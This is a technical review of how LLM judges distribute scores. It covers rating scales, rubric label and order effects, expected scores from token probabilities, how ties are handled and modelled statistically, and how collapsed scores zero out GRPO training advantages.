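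In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve people score the same 150 items on three scales. The models' average scores agreed best with the human averages on 0–5 and worst on 0–10, although the best scale varied by benchmark. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each scale was the best for at least one combination. Both studies measured agreement with human scores, not how concentrated the scores were, so they don't show whether changing the scale reduced collapse.

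### Letters, Roman numerals and reversed scales

A judge that gives most items a 4 may be favouring the numeral or the level it stands for. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated the two by replacing the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. They also listed the levels from best to worst or in random order. They kept the rest of the prompt almost the same and tested five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

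Depending on the judge and the dataset, using letters changed 18 to 37% of individual scores, Roman numerals changed 16 to 52%, and a best-to-worst order changed 20 to 46%. GPT-4o's scores usually changed the least, and Qwen3-8B's often changed the most. Some of these scores would have changed anyway, because judges don't always repeat their scores even at temperature 0, and the study had no repeated run for comparison.

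The overall distributions changed much less. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small gave 4 most often. These preferences largely remained under the new labels and orders, and only Qwen3-8B's distribution changed considerably. Most of these judges therefore seem to have favoured a level of quality, such as the second best, regardless of the symbol used for it.

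Reversing the scale is a stricter test of the same thing. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", reversed the other levels to match, and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. They also ran the original prompt twice to measure ordinary inconsistency. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale produced more disagreement than repeating the prompt in 34 of 35 cases, and the difference exceeded two percentage points in 30 of them.

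For GPT-4o-mini on news summaries, 90.1% of the scores matched on a repeated run, but only 65.2% matched after reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. A larger model was not necessarily less affected, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more affected than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

If a judge wrote 4 regardless of its meaning, every score would convert back to a 2 and none would match. So these judges mostly followed the meaning of the levels, and the numerals influenced a minority of scores. But the test cannot detect collapse at the midpoint. A 3 means the same in both directions, so if a judge gave every item a 3, all its scores would match.

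### Position in the rubric and the pull of a reference

Xu and colleagues measured judges' preference for particular positions in the rubric by having six open-weight models score each item ten times, with the levels rearranged so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no positional preference would choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

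An ordinary rubric lists the top score last, so a preference for the last position like Gemma's would concentrate more scores at the top of the scale. But a shift of about 11 percentage points cannot by itself explain why a judge gives most items the same score. Telling the judge to ignore the order hardly changed the preference, while giving it two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third.

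Reference answers influenced the overall distribution more strongly. Li and colleagues added a reference answer labelled with its score, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write and check references worth 1 to 4. With one of these in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give scores close to the reference's. A reference answer worth 3 could therefore produce central tendency.

A reference with a score of 5 changed between 35% and 49% of scores compared with no reference, but did not pull them towards 5 to the same degree. It also gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human scores. This fits the idea that judges compress their scores when they lack information. However, a reference also shows the judge what the top level looks like, and Li and colleagues did not try to separate the two effects.

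### Which causes have the best support

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the numerical range and how its ends are defined. The effect is large when the answers being scored are identical, and it appeared to some degree in all 17 judges. But the range mainly determines which number a judge repeats and how much that number is worth. It does not explain why so many answers get the same verdict.

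Reference scores come next because they can shift a whole score distribution, but only one study has tested them, using five judges. The effects of rubric order and labels are better replicated but smaller. They change many individual scores, but for most judges the most common score stays the same.

Post-training could explain more than any of these, since it might account for which score a judge repeats, but it has the weakest support. The only direct comparison of judges' score distributions before and after tuning covers four small models, whose developers have not disclosed all of the tuning data and methods. The comparison also cannot separate tuning's effect on how the models use numbers from its effect on their ability to judge.

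None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5.4 was the most capable closed model in the tests of range and reversal, and it was affected less than most models. The tests of letter grades and reference scores used older judges, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Xu and colleagues tested rubric order on newer models, but only open-weight ones. Outside researchers can't compare closed models before and after tuning, because the developers don't release the untuned versions.

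Open models allow a better test of tuning. Sato and colleagues considered tuning their own models too expensive, but differently tuned versions of the same base model already exist. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* used several such versions of Llama 3.1 in its random-number study. Having them score the same items would show whether instruction tuning is enough to concentrate the scores or whether preference tuning adds to the effect.

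## Experiments that read the score from the model's probabilities

Most of the studies so far used the score the judge printed. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word, or a symbol such as a digit) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 0, the judge prints only the most probable score.

Suppose a judge rates two responses from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives a probability of 0.9 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5. For the second, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. It prints a 4 both times. The expected score, $\sum_s s\,p(s)$, weights each possible score $s$ by its probability $p(s)$, which gives 4 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.1 for the first response and 4.4 for the second. The expected score therefore keeps a difference that the printed score loses. *TrustJudge* (2025), a method for making judges more consistent, is based on the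 same argument.

Expected scores avoid rounding, which can erase the order of compressed scores, but they don't widen the range. On a scale of 1 to 5, a response gets an expected score of 5 only if the judge puts all the probability on 5. Averaging also hides how the probability is spread. A judge that puts all of it on 3 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both give an expected score of 3.

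### G-Eval

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made early use of expected scores with language model judges in *G-EVAL*, and gave two reasons. On some tasks one digit dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, which lowered the variance of the scores and their correlation with human ratings. The models also printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied.

The table shows the average correlation with human ratings of news summaries, over four criteria.

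| Judge | Spearman, printed | Spearman, expected | Kendall, printed | Kendall, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

With GPT-4, the expected scores had a slightly higher Spearman coefficient than the printed scores but a lower Kendall coefficient. The paper attributes the lower Kendall result to ties, which raised the coefficient for the printed scores without making them better.

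OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so the G-Eval team estimated them by sampling 20 scores per text at a temperature of 1. For the two responses above, 20 samples each would rank the second higher about 98% of the time. If their probabilities of a 5 were 0.10 and 0.15, the second would rank higher only 59% of the time. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) used about 100 samples per text. With later models, researchers can often read the probabilities directly, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does with GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 100.

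### Expected scores against printed scores

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean of the judge's distribution (the expected score) with its mode (the score a judge prints at temperature 0). They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of responses in which one response was known to be better. In pointwise scoring, the judge scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9. It earned one point for scoring the better response higher and half a point for a tie. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs.

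| Judge | Printed, no reasoning | Expected, no reasoning | Printed, after reasoning | Expected, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Nearly all of the advantage came from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o printed the same score for both responses in 17% of the pairs, and the expected scores picked the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, to the accuracy, out of an actual gain of 4.0 points. For Llama, with 35% ties and 69% accuracy on them, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

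Asking GPT-4o to print scores on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, did not help in the same way. The printed scores were tied for 20% of the pairs, slightly more than before, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. This fits models' tendency to print round numbers on long scales.

Across all the pointwise and pairwise formats, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test set. Wang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders because judges favour particular positions. When the judge only named the better response, the gain came entirely from averaging the probabilities from the two orders before deciding, because with only two possible verdicts, the mean and the mode of the averaged distribution always pick the same response. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two printed verdicts conflict,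 but the average probability is 0.65, so A wins. Llama with reasoning, for example, improved from 68.9% to 74.2%.

Listwise judging was tested only with GPT-4o, and the mean and the mode were about equally accurate. When the judge wrote its ranking directly, the mode was right on 86.8% of the pairs in one dataset and the mean on 85.9%. The mean had a clear advantage only in squared error, which was 0.133 on that dataset, compared with 0.168 for the mode, because the mean also reflects how confident the judge is.

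### After written reasoning

Wang and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation before the score narrowed the distribution in every comparison. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise distributions on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, and Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which then determines the score.

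On average, reasoning lowered the accuracy of the expected scores in the table by 6.5 points and that of the printed scores by 1.4. The drop was much smaller for GPT-4o than for the small models. Reasoning did help the small models in some formats. When asked to name the better response on a second test set, MT-Bench, Prometheus was right 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it. The study used only one reasoning prompt per format, and none of its judges had been trained to reason at length.

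*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports an extreme case of narrowing. GPT-OSS-120B checked factual claims against evidence, wrote out its reasoning, and then chose one of four verdicts. In 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict was never below 0.99998. On a scale of 1 to 5, a distribution that narrow would keep the expected score within 0.0001 of the printed one. The reasoning has already settled the verdict before the model states it, so the last token only copies it. To measure the judge's uncertainty, one has to sample the whole response several times, including the reasoning, and average the scores, which takes far more compute than reading one set of probabilities.

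### Ratings from probabilities and activations

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, twelve judge models scored a preferred and a rejected chat response to each of 5,000 prompts. Their printed scores tied for 43% to 69% of the pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, depending on the judge, and for 23% to 48% on a scale of 1 to 10. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained for judging, gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

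The study tried three replacements for the printed score. The first was the expected score. The second was the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the response is good. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that sampling a yes or no instead would reduce this probability to a single bit. The third was a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict quality from the model's internal activations just before it writes the rating. The table gives the average accuracy on ten sets of pairs, with ties in the printed scores broken at random.

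| Judge | Printed, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.66 | failed | failed | 0.73 |

Prometheus failed because it did not follow the new prompts. For the three judges at the top of the table, expected scores ordered 4 to 6 more pairs per hundred correctly. Using expected scores hardly changed the correlation with existing ratings of single responses, which moved from 0.63 to 0.64 for Selene-1 and from 0.61 to 0.60 for Llama. The benefit was larger when the judges ranked 22 models' responses to the same prompt, a task closer to choosing the best answer. Agreement with GPT-5-mini's ranking rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1, although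 a model's ranking is a weaker reference than a human one.

Selene-1's expected scores still had little spread, but they had the highest accuracy in the table. A judge can therefore rank responses well even when its scores fall in a narrow range, as long as the scores are not rounded. The paper suggests stretching that range to fix the calibration, but this cannot add distinctions that the probabilities lack.

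The probes show that Qwen3 14B and Prometheus contained information about quality that their expected scores did not reflect. But probes need training data, and their results varied considerably between training runs. Some probes were trained on pairs in which a strong model had written the "good" response and a weak model the "bad" one. These were about as accurate as probes trained on preference data, but they may have partly learned to recognise how stronger models write.

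### Combining several judges' distributions

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues combined the score distributions of six small open judges. A small network trained on human scores gives each judge a weight for each item. The method takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, sharpens it, and calculates the expected score.

A geometric mean favors scores that the judges agree on, but one overconfident judge can bring a score's combined probability close to zero. If 4 and 5 are the only possible scores, and one judge gives the 5 a probability of 90% while another gives it 0.01%, an equal-weight geometric mean gives the 5 about 3% after normalization, compared with 45% for an ordinary average.

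Over ten combinations of dataset and scale, the trained method had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human scores, compared with 0.341 for the best single judge in each combination and 0.304 for a geometric mean with equal weights. Pooling the judges' distributions therefore did worse than using one well-chosen judge unless the weights were trained. The trained method's advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant in these ten combinations, but it became significant (p = 0.039) with six more. Its advantage over a simpler method that gave each judge a fixed weight remained inconclusive.

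The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, which limits how much combining them can help. The method also did badly on translations scored from 1 to 5, with a correlation of 0.04. Removing weak judges and retraining raised this to 0.16, slightly above the best single judge's 0.14.

A further comparison varied the network's inputs. The average correlation was 0.263 with only the printed scores, 0.310 with only the expected scores, and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries of the distribution, such as its entropy, raised it to 0.378, but this increase may have been due to chance. Expected and printed scores together therefore seem to provide most of the benefit.

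### Missing probabilities and misread tokens

Access to probabilities is uneven. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that assess images and text, could get only the 20 most probable tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave any missing score a probability of 0.00001. This matters little on a five-point scale but could matter on a 100-point one. *Cherry-pick Override* could get GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities only by switching providers, and 22% of the verdicts differed between the two. Another option is to ask the model to state the probability, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does with reasoning models. But a stated probability is a printed number, like a score, and the model may favour some values over others.

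Scores that span several tokens are easy to misread. Suppose a model writes 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, and gives a probability of 0.6 to 10 and 0.4 to 9. The expected score is 9.6, but a program that reads only the first token would treat the 10 as a 1 and report 4.2. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that Qwen3 models split 10 this way. This might be why Qwen3 14B's expected scores did so badly in the study of latent ratings, though that study attributes the result to poor calibration. The same model's "yes" probabilities worked well, and a one-word answer avoids the problem.

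The main experiment by Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a program reads the probabilities of the score tokens at a point where the model is about to write something else. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Qwen3 models usually began by answering the quoted question. In one example, the letter A had a probability of almost 1, and the five forecasts had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. Dividing each forecast's probability by that total still produced an ordinary-looking distribution. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49 (the chance that a success gets a higher forecast than a failure). When the researchers started the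 reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

A format error can make a judge appear to have central tendency when it has none. G-Eval's prompt ends with "Coherence:" and no space. Guo and colleagues ran its four criteria on seven open models, and the most probable next token was not a score in any of 44,800 cases. Adding a space before each score raised the probability of the options on Qwen3-4B from 0.00001 to 0.994, but all five options then began with the same token, the space. A program that read only that token gave the five scores equal probabilities, so every summary would get their average, 3, which is the midpoint of the scale. The scores were constant for all seven models on all four criteria. G-Eval's published GPT-4 results came from sampled scores, so they could not have had this fault.

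Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the allowed scores, what the model would write if left to continue, and whether each score starts with a different token. Scores can still be useful when the total is low. With G-Eval's original options, some correlations with human ratings reached 0.63 even though the model would have written something other than a score.

### Why finer scores are not automatically more valid

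A gap between scores of 4.1 and 4.4 is useful only if the judge tends to assign more probability to a 5 when a response is better. The gap could also reflect length, wording or a preference for one position in the rubric. Repeating the measurement would not expose such a bias. Using G-Eval, GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to those by freelance writers, even where human judges preferred the writers' summaries.

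In the study of latent ratings, a finer scale reduced ties in the printed scores, but the new distinctions were not always accurate. When InternLM2.5 20B moved from a 5-point to a 10-point scale, its tie rate fell from 69% to 34%. The share of pairs in the correct order rose by 17.4 percentage points and the share in the wrong order by 17.8, so the model did no better than chance on the pairs it newly separated. For Llama 70B, the correct share rose by 11.1 points and the wrong share by 4.3, so most of its new distinctions were correct.

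In Wang and colleagues' experiment, expected scores picked the better response in around 70% of the pairs that the printed scores had tied, which is better than chance. However, the experiment used only pairs with a clear winner, and for MT-Bench it dropped 682 of the 1,814 pairs because the human raters had disagreed. The study of latent ratings also left out ties, so a judge lost no marks in either study for separating two equally good responses, which expected scores almost always do. A fairer test would include such pairs, count two expected scores as tied when they differ by less than some threshold, and give credit for correct ties, as Deutsch and colleagues' pairwise accuracy does.

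## Ties in pairwise comparisons

Expected scores rarely tie, but most evaluations still use printed scores or verdicts. A tie in these can mean several things:

- Equal scores: the judge scores each answer separately and gives both the same number.
- A tie verdict: the judge sees both answers and declares a tie.
- A reversal: the judge changes its choice when the answers swap places, and the researcher records the conflicting verdicts as a tie.
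- Real equivalence: the answers are equally good for the purpose of the evaluation.

Equal scores, tie verdicts and reversals are results of the measurement, and each can occur whether or not the answers are really equivalent.

### How often judges tie

Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it saw both answers and could choose A, B or a tie, only 3.9% tied. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked the favoured answer in 78.5% of these pairs, ranging from 66.3% where the reference gap was small to 94.1% where it was large. GPT-5 could therefore detect differences between many of the answers it had scored equally.

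However, the direct comparison probably produced too few ties. The published figures imply that about 520 pairs were tied in both the scores and the reference labels. GPT-5's direct comparisons produced only about 270 ties, and about 80 of those were on pairs where the reference labels favoured one answer, so they can have included at most 200 or so of the 520. Comparing every pair also did worse than separate scoring, for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, when the task was to choose the best of four answers and Landesberg counted the tokens used.

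The output format has a large effect on how often evaluators give equal scores. *IdeaReward* (2026) compares 21 pointwise evaluators of research ideas. Language models that gave whole-number scores often tied more than 40 to 60% of pairs, while reward models, which output decimals, tied far fewer.

Tie rates vary even more. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models compare debate arguments on logic, rhetoric and contribution to resolving the dispute. Crowdworkers had tied 14 to 18% of the 13,952 pairs, depending on the criterion, while the models' tie rates ranged from 0.15% to 92%. The table shows the percentage of ties on logic, where the human figure was 14.4%.

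| Model | Plain prompt | With three examples | With detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 1.0 | 92.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 50.7 | 11.7 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.9 | 20.2 | 7.3 |
| Command R+ 104B | 12.4 | 28.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

The three examples showed a win for the first argument, a win for the second, and a tie. With them, Mistral 7B declared almost no ties but chose the second argument in 94.6% of pairs, which is no more informative than declaring ties. Llama 70B with examples agreed most closely with the crowdworkers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49), although it declared so few ties that it must have missed most of theirs. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so some of the human ties may be noise.

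Removing the tie option forces a judge to choose but doesn't make its choice more certain. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When the same judges had to pick a winner, their choice changed between repetitions on many questions with nearly equal scores.

Counting reversed verdicts as ties can produce as many ties as coarse scores do. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges chose the more relevant of two passages, then chose again with the order switched. A pair counted as a tie if the judge chose a different passage the second time. The tie rate ranged from about 24% to over 45%, and it was higher when the passages were closer in relevance. The paper concludes that the judges failed to detect the difference in relevance. But a judge that strongly prefers one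 position would also reverse its verdict on pairs where it does detect a difference, and those pairs would be recorded as ties too.

### TrustJudge

*TrustJudge* treats ties as a main cause of two kinds of contradiction. One kind, a score–comparison conflict, occurs when the answer with the higher score doesn't win the direct comparison, or when answers with equal scores don't tie. If a judge gives two answers a 4 and then prefers one of them, that counts as a conflict, although the comparison may have detected a difference too small to change the score.

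The other kind is a failure of transitivity. In a circular preference, A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. In a tie contradiction, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. The paper reports the share of sets of four or five answers that contain either failure, and finds that most failures involve ties.

A tie contradiction is not always an error. Suppose a judge can detect only differences of more than one point, and three answers are worth 5.0, 5.8 and 6.6. It will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but correctly prefer the third to the first.

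The paper attributes the conflicts to the loss, in printed scores, of differences that expected scores preserve. Its formal proof shows that such losses are possible, but not how common they are.

Its remedy for scores is to ask for a score on a 100-point scale, calculate the expected score and convert it back to the original scale. The text describes an ordinary normalisation of the probabilities, but the printed formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves. Taken literally, with scores from 1 to 100, the formula would turn a 90 given with probability 1 into 51.2, and a 10 given with probability 1 into 49.8. That would be severe central tendency, but the conflict measure would hardly detect it because that measure depends only on the order of the scores.

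The main remedy for comparisons is to sum the probabilities of each verdict, including a tie, over both orders of the answers, much as Wang and colleagues averaged them. When the printed verdicts conflict, the usual method records a tie, but the sums can still favour one answer. An alternative is to keep the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, meaning the model assigned that text a higher probability per token.

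The table gives percentages before and after the main remedies, on answers to prompts from two chatbot benchmarks.

| Judge | Score–comparison conflicts | Sets of four with a transitivity failure | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 32.4 → 8.1 | 72.1 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 20.3 → 3.8 | 75.7 → 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 7.2 → 1.9 | 80.4 → 81.6 |
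| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 11.7 → 2.8 | 78.7 → 81.5 |

Most of the reduction in conflicts came from simply using probabilities. A G-Eval-style method, which weights the scores by their probabilities without normalising them, came within 0.35 to 1.56 percentage points of the full remedy. In a separate test, the finer scale helped three of the four judges but made Llama 70B slightly worse. The perplexity method also reduced transitivity failures considerably, though usually by less than adding probabilities did.

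These results show more consistency but are weaker evidence of better judgment. Breaking ties automatically removes tie contradictions, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would have no circular preferences. The accuracy measure counted a tie as wrong when one answer was better, so even choosing at random would have turned about half of those ties into correct verdicts. The gain for Llama 70B was only 1.2 points.

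Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a judge to be consistent. The last stage of training rewards the judge when its scores and comparisons agree. Its agreement with human labels on a test set was 76.8%, compared with 74.5% without that stage.

### Two statistical models of ties

Researchers who rank models from pairwise comparisons often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets the chance that $a$ beats $b$ at $a/(a+b)$, which leaves no room for ties. Davidson (1970) added a parameter $\nu$ for how common ties are. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) gives the probabilities in this form:

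$$P(a\text{ wins}) = \frac{a}{a+b+\nu\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{ab}}{a+b+\nu\sqrt{ab}}$$

With $\nu = 1$, two competitors tie a third of the time if they are equally strong and 23% of the time if one is nine times as strong as the other. The ratio of wins to losses is $a/b$ for any $\nu$, so one can think of the judge as first deciding whether to declare a tie and, if not, choosing a winner by the Bradley–Terry rule.

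Rao and Kupper (1967) instead assumed that the judge perceives a noisy difference between the competitors and declares a tie when that difference is below a threshold. With $\theta \geq 1$ representing the threshold, the model is

$$P(a\text{ wins}) = \frac{a}{a+\theta b}, \qquad P(b\text{ wins}) = \frac{b}{b+\theta a}$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Here the ratio of wins to losses depends on the threshold as well as the strengths. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out, this violates Luce's choice axiom, the principle from which Davidson started.

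Suppose language models A and B are compared 100 times, with 70 ties, 18 wins for A and 12 wins for B. Davidson's model estimates that A is 18/12, or 1.5, times as strong as B, with $\nu = 4.8$. The threshold model estimates a ratio of only 1.27, with $\theta = 5.8$. Its estimate is lower because it treats decided comparisons as extreme cases, and a small average advantage makes extreme cases noticeably more common on one side. Both models fit these three counts exactly, so it is impossible to tell from them which model is right.

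### Half-wins or no ties

Many evaluations use simpler rules. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a score of (18 + 35)/100, or 53%. Dropping the ties gives 18/30, or 60%. The second figure looks much more impressive, but it is equally weak evidence that A is better.

| Treatment of ties | A's score | Standard error | Lead over 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 53% | 2.7 points | 1.1 |
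| Dropped | 60% | 8.9 points | 1.1 |

Counting ties as half-wins reduces both the lead and the standard error, because 70 of the 100 results are exactly 0.5. Treating the 53% as 53 wins and 47 losses would give a standard error of 5.0 points and make the evidence look even weaker than it is. Ocampo and colleagues count each tie as a win for both sides, which would give A 88 wins out of 170, or 51.8%.

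*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) tried different ways of handling ties on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Detecting a difference between closely matched models still took thousands of judgments, whether ties were dropped or split. Different ways of handling ties can also produce the same ranking. When every pair of competitors meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks them in the same order as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014).

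Both statistical models assume that ties are more common between closely matched competitors. The Arena data support this, with a median tie rate of 11.4% overall and 21.1% for close pairs. But a tie may also result from the question, for instance when it is so easy that both models answer it well. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), ties made up 30 to 40% of the comparisons in three datasets, and ignoring them when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later results by 1 to 3%.

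### Credit for correct ties

Anyone who tests a judge against human verdicts must also decide how much credit to give a correct tie. Deutsch and colleagues raised this problem in machine translation. GPT-4 tied 47 to 70% of the pairs in their data, depending on the languages, while two metrics trained to output decimal scores tied at most 1.3%. One version of Kendall's tau gave no credit for correct ties and, when humans had ordered a pair, penalised a tie as heavily as a reversal. Breaking a metric's ties at random could therefore raise the metric's coefficient by 0.5 or more.

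Pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correct ties puts metrics that never tie at a disadvantage. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold $\epsilon$. It tries the differences that occur in the data and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. With this calibration, the best metric reached 60.5% accuracy on English–German and GPT-4 reached 57.3%.

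A metric that tied every pair would have had an overall accuracy of 53.4%, because human ties were common. A collapsed judge can therefore appear reasonably accurate. Deutsch and colleagues also define precision (the share of the metric's ties that humans also tied) and recall (the share of human ties that the metric found), with equivalent measures for ordered pairs. The measures for ordered pairs reveal when a judge ties everything, since such a judge orders no pairs correctly.

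The calibrated threshold doesn't always carry over to new data. For one metric on Chinese–English, the best threshold for the 2021 data did not suit the 2022 data, possibly because the share of ties in human judgments had risen from 23% to 41%. Deutsch and colleagues choose the threshold on the test data itself, which allows a fair comparison of metrics but doesn't give users a threshold they can rely on for other data.

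Some evaluations exclude ties when measuring agreement, which gives higher figures. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of judges agreed on 66 to 76% of comparisons when ties counted as a verdict, and on 82 to 91% of those that neither judge called a tie. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), excluding ties raised every evaluator's agreement with people.

### When a tie is the right answer

A tie is right when two items don't differ in anything the evaluation is meant to measure, or differ so little that competent people would not consistently prefer one. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested judges on both kinds of pairs and on pairs with a clear difference.

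In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one also displayed citations. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. With a strict prompt, it correctly called every pair a tie. In other pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific. For 96% of these pairs, at least one of two human annotators called a tie. The judges called a tie in 96 to 100% of them when told to ignore presentation.

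In a further 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion but one left out a necessary step. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs, and the human tie rate was 9%. The judges' prompt put correctness first and used completeness of support as a tiebreaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still rated 42 of the pairs as ties, and DeepSeek V4-Flash rated 33 as ties. About five of each judge's ties matched a human tie, little better than the three or four expected by chance.

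The strictest prompt told judges to declare a tie whenever two answers reached the same correct conclusion, even if their reasoning differed. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the more complete answer only 2% of the time. Those ties followed the instructions and would be right in an evaluation of final answers alone, but not in one that is also meant to reward sound reasoning. A prompt that offers a tie therefore has to state which differences count.

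## Effects on rewards: derivations and training experiments

Developers also use judges' scores as rewards when they train other language models, and there a tie can leave the model with nothing to learn from. How much harm a collapsed judge does depends on how the training method uses the scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method from 2024, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each one. The advantage of answer $i$ is

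$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the division by the standard deviation was part of the original method and is still the default in many implementations.

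### What the formula does to collapsed scores

If every answer in a group gets the same score, every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero as well, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, and every advantage comes out as zero. The scores then teach the model nothing about that prompt, even if the answers differed greatly in quality. (Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and this penalty still applies.)

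Compression alone does no harm. Suppose the judge reports $ar_i + b$ instead of $r_i$, with $a > 0$. If the original scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the new ones have mean $am + b$ and standard deviation $as$, so

$$\frac{(ar_i + b) - (am + b)}{as} = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

and the advantages are the same as before. Severity and leniency cancel in the same way if they are constant. For example, eight answers with scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 have advantages from −1.63 to 1.63. A judge that moves every score four-fifths of the way towards 3 gives scores between 2.6 and 3.4, and the advantages are still −1.63 to 1.63. But if the judge can only print whole numbers, all eight scores become 3 and the advantages disappear.

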